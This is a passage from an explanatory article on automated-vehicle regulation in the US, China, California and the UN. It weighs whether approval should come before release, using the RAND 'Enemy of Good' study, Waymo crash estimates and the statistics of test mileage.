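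China requires approval before sale, but under US federal law manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency began updating it on 31 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include chapters on emergency responders and safety management, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

The House of Representatives passed a national bill in 2017, but the Senate did not. In February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced a new version, the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require a safety case and let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles without standard controls a year, instead of 2,500. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins.

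| Rule | Date in force |
|---|---|
| California's 30-second duty and notices of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 |
| China's driver-assistance standard | 1 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| China's Level 3 and 4 standard | 1 July 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | When each country adopts it |
| NHTSA's updated guidance | No date, and voluntary |

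### Should approval come before release?

Supporters of stricter approval can point out that companies now find some faults on public roads, where other people are exposed to them. The people in the ambulance that a stopped robotaxi delayed had not agreed to take part in a trial. A shared fault also appears with little warning, so a regulator that waits for evidence of harm may first see the fault in hundreds of cars.

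Opponents answer that delay also harms people. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a modelling study by Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND, found that releasing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, it would save hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The result depends on the cars being widely adopted and improving with use. It is also based on average death rates, so it is little help in judging the risk of a rare failure across a whole fleet.

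Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about 46 serious crashes a year. If an approval process caused a one-time delay of six months for another fleet of the same size, roughly 23 more serious crashes would happen. If the process also stopped one fleet-wide failure every ten years that would have caused 100 serious crashes, it would prevent an average of ten a year and make up for the delay in a little over two years. However, nobody knows whether the process would catch such a failure.

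Requiring approval before each software update, however, can delay safety fixes. If Waymo had needed to wait 30 days for approval of its school-bus fix, its cars would have kept passing stopped buses into December. Regulators can avoid that delay by approving a company's methods and then checking its results, as the Chinese and UN rules mostly require. But this approach relies on audits, which can miss problems. Knight Capital's review of its own controls found nothing wrong in the year before it lost $460 million.

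Testing before release is much better at finding some faults than others. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each permit stage for ordinary-sized cars. If a particular fault never appears over that distance, we can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about once in 17,000 miles. No practical trial will find a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles. But an inspector can cut a car's connection on a test track and see within minutes whether it leaves the lane before stopping.
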